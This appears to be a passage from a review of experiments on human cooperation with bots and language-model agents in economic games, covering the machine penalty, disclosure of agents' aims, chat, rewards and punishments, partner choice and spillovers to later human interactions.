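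Some other mistakes are harder to excuse. Once a player has defected, the computer defects until the game ends, so going back to cooperation earns 15 points instead of 30 and cannot make the computer cooperate again. Yet about half of the participants did it at least once, and about a quarter of the students did it in three or more games. Some may have been checking whether the computer really followed its rule. Such moves became rarer with practice but never disappeared.

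A different deviation became more common with practice. Many people cooperated for a few rounds and then defected, apparently hoping the game was about to end. Defecting in the last round would have earned them 120 points and let them escape the punishment. But the chance of another round was always the same, so they had no way to predict which round would be the last. Duffy and colleagues point out that in games between people, such a late defection could be mistaken for a loss of trust in the partner.

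They suggest that people have a sense of how much they usually gain from cooperating outside the laboratory, and rely on it when they can't work out the problem. Participants who did better on a test of careful reasoning earned more and made fewer of the pointless returns to cooperation. More patient participants started by cooperating more often, but only among those with lower test scores. Researchers on public goods games have treated habit and confusion as rival explanations for why people give to computers, but people may give out of habit because they are confused.

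The experiment is encouraging for designers who disclose a bot's rule, but it doesn't measure the effect of disclosure, because every participant knew the rule and no group played the same computer without knowing it. A third group of students played longer games. At a continuation probability of 0.85, they opened with cooperation 78% of the time, compared with 57% that Blonski and colleagues found for their profit maximiser. The payoffs and participants also differed, so this comparison is only a hint.

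An experiment by Andreoni and Miller (1993), which Duffy and colleagues cite, more directly varied what people knew about the rule. Participants played games of fixed length and knew the chance that their opponent was a robot playing tit-for-tat rather than another person. The higher this chance, the more they cooperated. Even a selfish player has reason to cooperate with such a robot until near the end of the game.

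### Judging a goal from play

People can also work out a machine's objective for themselves. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) let 501 participants in three studies form impressions of trained agents. The studies used a game called Coins, in which two players move around a small grid and pick up coins in either player's colour. In the first study, every coin earned its collector a point, but taking a coin of the partner's colour took two points from the partner, so the players' combined score was highest if each left the other's coins alone.

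The researchers trained four agents by reinforcement learning. Two had an objective that counted only their own reward. The other two had an objective that also counted the partner's reward and favoured a balance between the two rewards, which makes them non-materialistic in the strict sense. The researchers then made one agent of each kind clumsy by overriding about half of its moves.

The agents' objectives were visible in their play, since only the prosocial ones learned to leave their partner's coins alone. In the first study, 101 people played twelve one-minute rounds and rated their partner after each. They saw the prosocial agents as much warmer and better-intentioned than the selfish ones, and the steady agents as more competent than the clumsy ones. They rated a given agent fairly consistently from round to round.

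People can learn something about a bot's objective from a minute of play, even if nobody tells them what it is. A description of the bot therefore has most of its effect before the first move, which agrees with the finding in *Predicting the Machine* that a description changes early expectations but not later learning. A description may also matter more in games like the prisoner's dilemma, where a bot has only two moves and could cooperate out of generosity or calculation, than in Coins, where a player can see a partner walk past a coin it could have taken.

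The ratings were also a better predictor of which agents people preferred than the points they had earned with each. In the third study, 301 people played one round with a single agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. Their impressions again predicted the choice better than their scores did. People were apparently responding to more than their own winnings. But the studies were designed to measure impressions and preferences, not whether people left the prosocial agents' coins alone in return. Someone who planned to take those coins would also have good reason to choose the same partner again.

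## Language models as partners: what people assume about their motives

People who played Coins knew nothing about the agents until they saw them move. But most people already have some idea of what ChatGPT is like before they play a game with it, and that idea may be wrong. If they mistake a generous partner for a selfish one, telling them its actual aims could make them more cooperative.

### When ChatGPT decides for someone else

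In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond when ChatGPT makes a partner's decisions. Of their 3,552 participants, 2,905 played five games, and the other 647 tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones. Four games were an ultimatum game, a trust game, a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. In the fifth, a coordination game, each player picked one of five planets, and both earned 5 points if their choices matched and 2 if they didn't.

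The partner was always a real person who received whatever ChatGPT earned, so only the decision maker changed. In most versions, participants made two choices in each situation, one in case the partner decided and one in case ChatGPT did. They received no results between games, so they couldn't learn how ChatGPT played.

| Participants' decision | If a human decided for the partner | If ChatGPT decided | What ChatGPT did in the partner's role |
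| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust game, sent money | 74% | 62% | Returned little |
| Trust game, points returned out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 | Often sent money |
| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperated | 56% | 49% | Always cooperated |
| Stag hunt, cooperated | 76% | 70% | Always cooperated |
| Coordination game, picked Earth (the most popular choice) | 69% | 60% | Rarely picked Earth |
| Ultimatum game, points offered out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 | Accepted lower offers than people did |
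| Ultimatum game, lowest acceptable offer | 4.12 | 4.17 | Offered more than people did |

All seven differences were statistically significant, though the last was tiny. Nearly half of the participants had used ChatGPT before, and their experience did not significantly reduce the effect.

In another version, partners could secretly delegate to ChatGPT, and participants made a single choice without knowing who would decide. They behaved as they did with humans. Dvorak and colleagues combined all seven decisions into an index, which averaged 0.71 for these unknown partners. When delegation was open, the index was also 0.71 for partners who decided for themselves, but 0.63 for those who delegated. Partners who could delegate secretly did so in 41% of decisions. If participants had allowed for this, their index should have been about 0.68.

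Perhaps people give an unknown partner the benefit of the doubt. But the format may also have exaggerated the effect of knowing the partner's identity. Participants who had to enter one choice for a human and another for ChatGPT may have taken this as a hint that their choices should differ, while participants with an unknown partner received no such hint.

### Who lost money

In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), Dvorak and colleagues calculated that the lower cooperation cut average payoffs by 6%. The loss was about 3% in the prisoner's dilemma, 3.5% for each side in the trust game, 7% in the stag hunt, 9% in the coordination game and 10% for each side in the ultimatum game. They calculated these figures by matching people who thought they were facing ChatGPT with one another. This left out ChatGPT's own moves, so the lower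 cooperation did not necessarily make people poorer.

The published version includes them, and most of the losses turn into gains. Average payoffs rose in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the ultimatum game. In the trust game, the second mover gained, but the first mover lost if ChatGPT took over at random. People were clearly worse off only in the coordination game.

An average gain can still hide a loss for one side. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earned each player 5 points and mutual defection 3, while a lone defector earned 8 and a lone cooperator 1. Two people who each cooperate 56% of the time earn about 4.4 points each. Someone who cooperates 49% of the time with ChatGPT, which always cooperates, earns

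0.49 × 5 + 0.51 × 8 = 6.5,

while the person ChatGPT represents earns

0.49 × 5 + 0.51 × 1 = 3.0.

The average rises to about 4.7, but ChatGPT's generosity mostly benefits the other player. The person who relied on ChatGPT loses about a third of their earnings and ends up with no more than under mutual defection.

### Mistaken distrust and lower concern

Whether correct information would help depends on how much of the drop came from distrust and how much from a readiness to exploit the partner. Dvorak and colleagues consider a general lack of trust the most natural explanation, but say they can't identify the mechanism. Their measure of "belief in kindness" fell from 0.66 for humans to 0.61 for ChatGPT, but they calculated it from decisions to trust and cooperate, which also depend on how much people care about the partner.

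After the games, participants rated AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than humans (2.08 against 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4). They also said they cared less about equality when AI decided for the other person (2.99 against 3.26). Both explanations therefore have some support. Unlike those in Karpus and colleagues' study, participants did not predict ChatGPT's move in each game, but the games themselves help to distinguish between the two explanations.

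The stag hunt is the clearest case of mistaken distrust. Mutual cooperation earned 8 points each and mutual defection 4, while a lone defector earned 5 and a lone cooperator 1. A player who cares only about money should cooperate if the partner is at least 50% likely to do so. Since ChatGPT always cooperated, everyone who defected against it gave up 3 points. Participants seem to have made the same mistake when ChatGPT could play for them, because they openly delegated only 24% of their stag hunt moves, the lowest share in any situation. Dvorak and colleagues suggest that they didn't want to risk ChatGPT defecting.

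People had better reason to distrust ChatGPT in the trust game, where it returned little and a first mover who sent 2 points profited only if more than 2 came back. Accurate information about ChatGPT would have given them another reason not to send points. In the coordination game, neither player could gain at the other's expense, so the drop must have come from doubts about what ChatGPT would pick. Telling people that it would try to match their choice would not have removed those doubts, because they also needed to know which planet it would pick.

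Second movers in the trust game did not have to guess what their partner would do. They returned about 8% less when ChatGPT had sent the money, so they either cared less about the person behind it or felt less obliged to return a favour that person had not chosen to do. The lower offers in the ultimatum game could reflect less concern for equality or a correct guess that ChatGPT would accept less.

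In the prisoner's dilemma, correct information could remove the distrust without producing much cooperation. Suppose that a player knows ChatGPT will cooperate and, when ahead, puts a weight of r on the partner's payoff and 1 − r on their own. Cooperation is worth 5 to this player and defection is worth 8(1 − r) + r, or 8 − 7r, so cooperation is better only if r is at least 3/7, or 0.43. Von Schenk and colleagues found an average weight of 0.35 for a human partner and about 0.25 for a machine whose earnings went to a human. A player with these average weights would defect against either. Knowing that ChatGPT will cooperate would therefore change the behaviour only of people with an unusually strong concern for the partner.

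Dvorak and colleagues also came close to telling participants what ChatGPT's objective was. In half of the versions, participants first answered seven questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred selfishness or altruism. They knew that ChatGPT would follow their own answers when it decided for them and their partner's answers when it decided for their partner. This did not significantly change how they treated ChatGPT. But they didn't see their partner's answers, so they didn't know what preferences ChatGPT was meant to follow when it decided for their partner. They also doubted that it represented the other person well. Blonski and colleagues' participants likewise cooperated less with an algorithm they knew copied people than with people.

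### Cooperative, fair and selfish agents

The experiment in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* varied the model's aims. In it, 1,152 students at Chinese universities played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each time. Before each move, the two players sent each other two messages. Half of the students knew whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines", and the other half knew only that their partners could be either.

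The machines were GPT-4 agents, each prompted with one of three personas. The cooperative agent's prompt described a person who wants to maximise both players' payoffs and cares about the other player's feelings. The selfish agent was motivated only by its own payoff. The fair agent was meant to maximise its own payoff but also care about fairness and the other player, while putting its own interests somewhat ahead. So only the cooperative agent was clearly non-materialistic. The prompts did not specify which move to make or whether to keep promises.

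The table covers the students who knew what their partners were. Students rated their partners from −3 to 3 after the last round.

| | Human partner | Fair agent | Cooperative agent | Selfish agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students' cooperation, compared with a human partner | – | 4 points lower | 17 points lower | 27 points lower |
| Rounds with an agreement to cooperate | 75.5% | 87.5% | 81.1% | 79.7% |
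| Agreements that students broke | 45.2% | 56.8% | 68.2% | 79.2% |
| Agreements that the agent broke | – | 9.6% | 0% | 71.7% |
| Rating of the partner's trustworthiness | −0.59 | 1.45 | 2.42 | −1.42 |
| Rating of the partner's intelligence | 0.65 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.61 |

People cooperated 4 points less with fair agents than with humans. The difference was not significant, and the researchers conclude that the fair agents overcame the machine penalty. But the margin of error runs from 5 points more cooperation with fair agents to 13 points less, so the result doesn't rule out a penalty as large as the one Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found.

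Students cooperated about equally with fair agents and with other students, but they broke their promises to fair agents more often, even though the fair agents kept about 90% of their own promises and the students only 55%. Cooperation was still similar mainly because students reached more agreements with fair agents. Multiplying the figures in the table shows that students agreed to cooperate and then did so in about 41% of rounds with humans and 38% with fair agents. (The reported effect size implies that human pairs reached agreement in about 80% of rounds, not 75.5%, so one of these figures may be wrong.)

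Students rated the cooperative agents as the most trustworthy and gave them 2.66 out of 3 for cooperativeness, but the students broke more than two-thirds of their agreements with them. This looks like exploitation. Distrust can't easily explain it, because these agents never broke a promise and the students seem to have noticed.

Defecting on a partner who cooperated earned a player only 10 points more (80 instead of 70) but cut the partner's payoff from 70 to 10. A player who knows that the partner will cooperate should therefore cooperate too if they give the partner's payoff a weight of at least 1/7, or 0.14. Von Schenk and colleagues found that the average weight people gave a machine's payoff was well above this when the machine earned for a person, but about zero when it earned for nobody. The paper on the students' game mentions no one who received the agents' points, so the students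 may have felt that they were hurting no one. If so, naming a beneficiary might have increased cooperation with the cooperative agents more than changing their persona.

### Why the fair agents did better

The researchers' explanation is strong reciprocity, a willingness to cooperate combined with a readiness to stop if others don't. They argue that the fair agents behaved in this recognisably human way and so made cooperation seem normal. Game theory experts who read the agents' reasoning attributed most of the fair agents' broken promises to fear of a loss or an unequal result. Students also earned a bonus for correctly guessing what share of other students' choices were cooperative. Those who played with fair agents guessed 54%, compared with 39% for those who played with cooperative agents and 37% for those who played with humans.

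Across the three kinds of agent, students cooperated most with those that broke a few promises, and less with those that broke none or many. But the researchers did not vary the number of broken promises separately from the persona, so this pattern is largely the same finding as fair agents doing best. The fair agents' messages, or some other difference, could explain it.

The fair agents rarely let students down. At the rates in the table, a student would have met fewer than one broken promise in ten rounds. The occasional breach did not make cooperation more profitable either. Against a partner who cooperates 90% of the time, defecting earns 76 points on average and cooperating earns 64. That 12-point gain is slightly larger than the 10-point gain from defecting against a partner who always cooperates. Students would have needed some other reason to treat the fair agents better, such as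 respect. Perceived intelligence predicted cooperation with the agents more strongly than perceived trustworthiness did, and students rated the cooperative agents as the least intelligent, perhaps because they saw unconditional generosity as foolish.

A more basic weakness of the comparison is that, among the students who knew what their partners were, those who met fair agents studied in Xi'an, while those who met the other three kinds of partner studied in Kunming. Some of the fair agents' advantage could therefore reflect differences between the students in the two cities.

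The other half of the experiment, in which students did not know for certain what their partners were, gives only partial support. Students again cooperated most with humans and fair agents. But they cooperated only 4 points more with fair agents than with cooperative agents, compared with 13 points in the first half, and the smaller gap was not significant in the researchers' pairwise comparison. The fair agents played in Xi'an and the cooperative agents in Taiyuan, so location differed here too.

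### What the students knew about the agents' aims

The researchers called all three kinds of agent "intelligent machines" and never told students about the personas. They also prompted the agents not to reveal that they were AI assistants. Students had to infer an agent's aims from its messages and the moves they saw after each round. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to machines with different aims, but not how they respond when told what those aims are.

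The results still give some reason to doubt that disclosure alone would help the cooperative agents. By the end, students already thought highly of these agents' intentions, so telling them that the agents cared about both players would have confirmed what they believed. It might have mattered more in the first round, before they had seen any outcomes. Disclosure could also have hurt the fair agents, since an accurate description would have said that they put their own interests first. An experiment that tested each persona with and without a true description could settle this.

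The experiment also cannot show how much the result depended on talking, because the paper reports only games with messages. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) does vary communication, using the newer model GPT-5.2.

### Expecting reason, cooperation and fairness

People sometimes expect at least as much of language models as of humans. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a guessing game in groups of three. Each player chose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two-thirds of the group's average won £3, split between any who tied. If all players reason fully and expect the others to do the same, they all choose zero.

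Students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who chose zero was 4% against other students and 15% against the models. Of the 11 students who chose zero against the models, six said they expected the models to reason their way to zero, and four expected the models to cooperate by choosing zero so that everyone would share the prize.

Both models chose 50. The students had greatly overestimated the models' reasoning, but the mistake did not hurt their results. With two opponents at 50, a student who chose zero faced a target of about 22, which is closer to zero than to 50. Any number below 50 would have won. People can therefore keep a false belief about a machine even when they see that they have won.

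Four students are also very weak evidence that people expect cooperation from language models. The prize was fixed, so cooperation could only change how it was divided, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma cooperation increases the group's total payoff. Every student played against humans first. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the session that began with the three-player game, the difference in average choices was no longer significant, which suggests that practice explains part of the difference.

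People may also apply different standards to a machine, whatever they expect it to do. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in the United Kingdom and the United States to rate how appropriate various decisions were when made by a person or by a language model acting for a person. Participants earned a bonus if their rating matched the most common one, which gave them a reason to report the shared standard rather than their private opinion.

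In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the UK rated how appropriate it was to divide £10 in each possible whole-pound split in a dictator game. They judged offers from a model less appropriate, although the most common ratings did not change. In the ultimatum game, people considered it more appropriate to reject an offer from a machine than one from a human, but they did not object more when a machine rejected an offer.

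People already know the offer when they make these judgements, so they don't have to guess the machine's next move. The judgements could help explain why Dvorak and colleagues' participants demanded slightly more from ChatGPT than from a human. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people may suspect someone of using a machine to avoid blame for a mean offer. But their participants mostly judged what machines do to people, so we can't tell from the results whether people feel entitled to give machines less. If a company announces that its bot is fair, customers may hold the bot to a stricter standard and still feel free to take advantage of it.

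### Newer models

Participants in these experiments misjudged the behaviour of models that are now old. Dvorak and colleagues used the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, Barak and Costa-Gomes used GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, and the agents with personas ran on GPT-4. In *Nicer Than Humans*, two early models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, cooperated more than people typically do in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and were especially forgiving towards opponents who defected less than 30% of the time.

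Later models have not become consistently more generous or more selfish. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists fifteen studies that compare language models with people. In one, GPT-3.5 divided money more fairly than people did. Another found that GPT-3.5 behaved much like people, especially in bargaining, but described GPT-4 as "hyper-rational". According to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), models from different companies and generations have become more alike in competitive games but still differ in how they cooperate.

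The same persona can produce different behaviour in different models. The researchers who gave GPT-4 its three personas also simulated games with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The cooperative agents nearly always kept their promises, whichever model they ran on. Among the fair agents, however, those based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke the most promises and those based on GPT-4 the fewest. Telling people that an agent is "fair" would therefore give them only a rough idea of how often it will cooperate.

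The version of ChatGPT in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment accepted lower offers than people did. In Fu and colleagues' bargaining experiment, the much newer GPT-5.4 often refused low offers, even though refusing usually left it worse off. The two games differ, but someone who expected GPT-5.4 to accept almost any offer would be wrong.

A model's moves can also be a poor guide to its aims. PsyPost's *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* describes a study in which language models adapted to the rules of a game but failed to identify dominant strategies, moves that are best whatever the other players do. Defection is the dominant strategy in a single prisoner's dilemma for a player who wants only money. A model that overlooks this could cooperate without being generous, and a more capable successor with the same aims might defect. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between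 Humans and LLMs* reports that some leading models already showed deeper strategic behaviour than people in repeated rock-paper-scissors against opponents with fixed, exploitable strategies. People who learned what to expect from one model may therefore need new information when its developer replaces it, even if the stated objective stays the same.

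## Talk, sanctions and choice of partner after disclosure

Researchers have tried to restore cooperation with machines that people know are machines by letting participants talk to the machines, reward and punish them, or choose between them and human partners. A language model can describe its intended strategy to each new partner, so people don't have to guess it from their experience of other models.

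### One conversation before play

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The October 2026 version of the paper covers 234 participants, who each played seven games. After every round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. Participants knew their partner was an AI chatbot, and it began each game with no memory of earlier ones. One group couldn't chat with it, another chatted once before each game, and a third chatted before every round. A fourth group chatted with another person before every round.

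| | AI, no chat | AI, one chat | AI, chat every round | Human, chat every round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperation, all rounds | 49% | 84% | 85% | 76% |
| Cooperation, first round of each game | 58% | 92% | 89% | 83% |
| Cooperation, last three games | 55% | 84% | 83% | 80% |

A single conversation raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added almost nothing. When people could chat every round, they cooperated slightly more with the AI than with a human, though the difference was not quite significant and had mostly disappeared by the last three games. There was therefore no sign of a machine penalty when people could talk. No human pairs played without chat, so the size of the penalty without it is unknown.

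In each round, both players earned 30 points if they both cooperated and 17 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator earned nothing. GPT-5.2 nearly always opened with cooperation, and without chat it mostly played tit-for-tat. Over a game of average length against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates earns 150 points and one who always defects earns 105, so people who defected usually reduced their own earnings. Some may have expected the AI to defect, while others may have expected it to keep cooperating whatever they did.

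The AI's messages corrected both mistakes. Before play, 98% of its statements contained a recognisable rule, most often tit-for-tat, and 96% included a threat to punish defection. Only 21% of people's statements contained a rule, so the chat was largely a way for the AI to disclose its strategy.

Anwar and Georgalos also report that players honoured 94–98% of their promises to cooperate if the partner did, but carried out only half of their threats. They take this as evidence that people feel bound by promises they make to a machine. However, the paper's counts show that the AI, GPT-5.2, made about 95% of these promises before play, 98% of those during play and nearly all the threats, so the figures mainly describe how reliable it was.

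A designer could have an agent state a simple rule and then follow it. GPT-5.2 achieved high cooperation this way with few emotional or social messages. No group read the AI's rule without being able to reply, so it is less clear whether the conversation itself was necessary. The result also does not show that talking made people care about the AI's earnings, since people earned more by cooperating anyway. An agent that promised to cooperate unconditionally might have done worse.

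### Did people trust the AI or just never need to retaliate?

Anwar and Georgalos compared people's moves with six possible strategies. They assumed that each person followed one strategy but made occasional mistakes. If people make mistakes 10% of the time, each move that fits a strategy has a probability of 0.9 and each move that doesn't has a probability of 0.1. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of a person's whole record under that strategy. They then looked for the mix of strategies and the mistake rate that made everyone's records most likely.

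| Estimated share of people | AI, no chat | AI, one chat | AI, chat every round | Human, chat every round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Other strategies | 5% | 20% | 42% | 12% |

With chat before every round, people most often reciprocated with a human and cooperated unconditionally with the AI. This difference doesn't show that people trusted the AI more, because the AI rarely defected first and so gave them little occasion to retaliate. Tit-for-tat with a partner who never defects looks the same as unconditional cooperation. Anwar and Georgalos warn that only rounds after a defection can tell these strategies apart. Those made up 16% of rounds with the AI and 29% with a human.

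The difference in unconditional cooperation was also not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from −1 to 52 percentage points. The pattern may not have lasted. In the March 2026 version of the paper, only an estimated 12% of people who chatted with the AI every round were unconditional cooperators in the last three games.

That earlier version drew nearly the opposite conclusion about trust. It included only the two groups that chatted with the AI, and compared them with human pairs from an experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler (2024). In the last three games, the human pairs cooperated 94% of the time after one chat and 99% when they chatted every round, while cooperation with the AI stayed at about 82%. Anwar and Georgalos concluded that people cooperated with AI but didn't trust it as they trusted other people, and protected themselves with strategies such as grim trigger.

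Their own human pairs, added in the October version, cooperated only 80% of the time in the last three games, and the gap disappeared. According to the October version, the cooperation rates aren't comparable because players in the older experiment saw a wrong report of a move 10% of the time. But wrong reports should make cooperation harder, so they don't explain why the older pairs cooperated more. The finding of no machine penalty therefore depends heavily on which humans the AI is compared with.

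### Rewards and punishments

Talk is a less effective remedy if a machine can't hold a conversation or people don't believe what it says. *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners assumed to be machines* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) studied material ways for people to influence one another instead. In its public goods game, 1,988 Americans played 20 rounds in groups of four. Each player had 20 tokens a round, and each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every group member.

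Some participants read that their three partners were people, and others read that their partners were machines, described as "computer programs that make decisions". All the partners were in fact people, so any gap between the two conditions came from what participants believed about their partners, or from how groups responded to those beliefs, rather than from how machines play.

In some versions, participants could spend 4 tokens after each round to give another member 12 tokens or to take 12 away. The table shows how much less people contributed when they thought their partners were machines.

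| What participants could do after each round | Gap in contributions, in tokens (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- |
| See only the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each member's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| Also reward members | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| Also punish members | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Also reward or punish members | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards and punishments each raised contributions, whether people thought they were playing with humans or with machines, but the gap between the two groups closed only when people had both tools. Compared with having just one, having both raised contributions by 1.8 tokens among people who thought they were playing with machines. Contributions fell by about one token among those who thought they were playing with humans, though that fall could be due to chance. The gap may therefore have closed partly because people contributed slightly less when they thought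 they were playing with humans.

People also rewarded supposed machines less often. When they could only reward, they took 73% of their opportunities to reward supposed humans and 47% of their opportunities to reward supposed machines. When they could also punish, these rates fell to 46% and 31%. Punishment was rare throughout, at 2–4% of opportunities.

When only rewards were possible, participants who received two or three rewards from supposed humans kept their contributions steady, while those who received them from supposed machines contributed less in the next round. Makovi and colleagues suggest that people were testing whether the machines would still reward them if they contributed less. They stopped doing this when punishment was also possible. The explanation fits the earlier evidence that people exploit machines when it pays, but Makovi and colleagues thought of it after seeing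 the data, so a new experiment would have to confirm it.

Rewards were unusually profitable in this game. Each of the four members gained 12 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything rather than nothing, and another 24 if they all rewarded one another. A reward to a supposed machine is therefore weak evidence of goodwill, because the giver could hope for one in return. People gave fewer rewards when they could also punish, so average bonuses were lower with both options ($3.83) than with rewards alone ($4.21).

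Designers who want more cooperation overall could therefore use rewards alone, and add punishment only if it matters that people treat machines and humans alike. Adding punishment would mean giving machines the power to take money from people, which customers may not accept, and real machines might use that power differently from the people who played their part here. The experiment leaves open whether a smaller or less profitable reward would work.

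The gap depended on how many machines people thought they faced. In an additional version without rewards or punishments, participants who believed only one or two of their partners were machines contributed as much as those in groups described as all human. Mutzner and colleagues likewise found that labelling one group member as AI made no detectable difference.

### Learning to choose generous bots

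People can also avoid machines if they can choose their partner. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on this choice with 975 people from the UK and the United States. A player called the selector sent two candidates the same question, read their replies, and then either kept 10 points or invested them in one of the candidates. The experimenters tripled any investment, and the chosen candidate decided how many of the 30 points to return.

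In the mixed groups, five selectors repeatedly met different pairs drawn from five human candidates and five bots running on GPT-4o. The bots' prompts gave them the rules and a personality, but did not tell them how to play. In the first experiment, the bots returned 19 points on average, compared with 11 for humans, and their promises were more reliable. The researchers also tested five other language models with the same instructions, and four of them returned more than people did.

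Selectors in that experiment didn't know which candidates were bots. They chose bots 41% of the time and humans 45%, even though the bots' replies were more than twice as long and so fairly easy to recognise. They expected almost the same return from both, about 14 points from bots and 13 from humans.

Jiang and colleagues explain this with a simple model of learning, in which an expectation moves part of the way towards each new result:

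new expectation = old expectation + α × (actual return − old expectation).

Here α is the learning rate. If α is 0.2 and a selector who expects 13 points from a human receives 8, the selector will expect 12 from the next human. When identities were hidden, a disappointment like this also lowered what selectors expected from bots, and generous bots raised what they expected from humans, so humans got some of the credit for the bots' generosity.

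In the second experiment, some groups saw icons that identified humans and bots.

| Selectors' choices with identities disclosed | Bot | Human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First two rounds | 36% | 53% |
| Last five of ten rounds | 54% | 39% |

Disclosure lowered the bots' chances of being chosen at first, then raised them. Selectors could learn about humans and bots separately, so humans who returned less than expected no longer damaged the bots' reputation. Selectors still underestimated how much the bots would return, but by less than when identities were hidden.

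Even in the first two rounds, selectors expected about 14 points from bots and 12 from humans, so low expectations don't explain their initial reluctance to choose bots. Perhaps they wanted the points that the candidate kept to go to a person. By these expectations, choosing a human would give the selector 1.6 fewer points and leave the human with about 18, so a selector who valued the human's points at a tenth of their own would have reason to choose the human. But the candidate would usually end up ahead of the selector, and von Schenk and colleagues found that people showed almost no generosity towards someone who was ahead of them. Some selectors may just have been more comfortable with people.

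A third experiment, with 18 rounds, gave the same result when identities were disclosed. When they were hidden, selectors again eventually chose bots more often than humans, but they also became more likely to keep their points than invest them. Human candidates did little to compete. In the second experiment's labelled groups, they even returned less as the game went on, which made up for being chosen less often.

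### Why the bias faded here but not in 2019

The bias against a declared bot lasted through 50 rounds in Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' 2019 experiment. Jiang and colleagues attribute their more hopeful result to repetition and clear feedback, which many earlier studies lacked. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, since participants in the 2019 experiment played far more rounds.

A more important difference may be what people could gain from learning that the bot was generous. A selector gains by choosing the bot, while a player in a prisoner's dilemma who learns that a partner is cooperative may see a chance to exploit it. Self-interest can explain both responses, but only choosing the bot counts as cooperation.

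After each round, the selectors also saw what both candidates had decided to return, so they could compare humans and bots directly. Participants in the 2019 study had only one partner, so they couldn't tell whether another kind would have treated them better. An initial bias against bots could also sustain itself in that study, because S++ reacted to defections. GPT-4o received no information about earlier rounds, so a selector who avoided bots at first found them just as generous later.

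For designers, this suggests labelling bots consistently and showing people the result of each interaction, so that people can connect good results with the bots. Letting people compare bots with the alternative may also help. But the experiments tested whether people would rely on generous bots, not whether they would be generous in return. No group was told the bots' average return, or anything about their objective, before the first round, and this information might have prevented the initial avoidance.

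### Later cooperation with people

A bot can also affect people who never deal with it, if its partners treat others differently afterwards. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) tested this in two experiments with 4,171 American adults. Participants first played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a partner labelled as a bot or a human. Whatever the label, the partner was a simple program that always cooperated, always defected, played tit-for-tat or moved at random. Participants then played another ten rounds with a real person.

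In the first ten rounds, people cooperated less with a supposed bot than with a supposed human, and increasingly took advantage of a bot that always cooperated. Yet by the end they cooperated more with a bot that always defected than with a supposed human who did the same. Harrell and Traeger suggest that people may have been trying to coax the bot into cooperating, or may have tolerated behaviour they wouldn't accept from a person.

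The first partner's label and strategy both affected how people treated the second partner. The table gives odds ratios, where the odds of cooperation are the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting. A ratio below 1 means the odds of cooperation fell.

| Effect on cooperation with the new human partner | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First partner labelled a bot rather than a human | 0.48 | 0.74 |
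| First partner played tit-for-tat rather than at random | 3.11 | 1.93 |
| First partner always cooperated rather than moving at random | 1.86 | 1.60 |

For someone who would otherwise cooperate 60% of the time, an odds ratio of 0.48 lowers the chance to 42%, and one of 0.74 lowers it to 53%. The second experiment gives the better estimate. In the first, both members of a new pair had previously met the same kind of partner, so they could reinforce each other's habits. Those who had played with a bot were also more suspicious that their new partner wasn't real. The second experiment paired people regardless of their earlier partner, and this difference in suspicion disappeared.

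Good behaviour by a bot raised cooperation with the next partner about as much as good behaviour by a supposed human. Multiplying the ratios for the second experiment (0.74 × 1.93) gives 1.43, so people who had met a declared tit-for-tat bot were more cooperative afterwards than those who had met a supposed human moving at random. But the benefit had faded by about the fifth round with the new partner if the first had played tit-for-tat, and by the third if the first had always cooperated. People whose first partner had always defected started normally with the new partner but then cooperated less and less.

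Harrell and Traeger think that playing with a bot reduces empathy, and that the reduction persists. In the second experiment, people reported less empathy for a bot before the game began, and those with less empathy cooperated less with the next person. Adjusting for empathy moved the label's odds ratio from 0.74 to 0.82, so empathy could explain only part of the label's effect. The researchers measured empathy but didn't vary it, so other differences between the participants could explain its link with cooperation.

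A designer who cares about these side effects has some reason to prefer a bot that reciprocates over one that cooperates unconditionally. Tit-for-tat led to more cooperation later in both experiments, and it gives people fewer chances to practise exploiting a partner. But every participant played first with a supposed bot or a supposed human, and no group went straight to the second game. The experiments therefore can't show whether playing with a bot makes people less cooperative or playing with a person makes them more cooperative.
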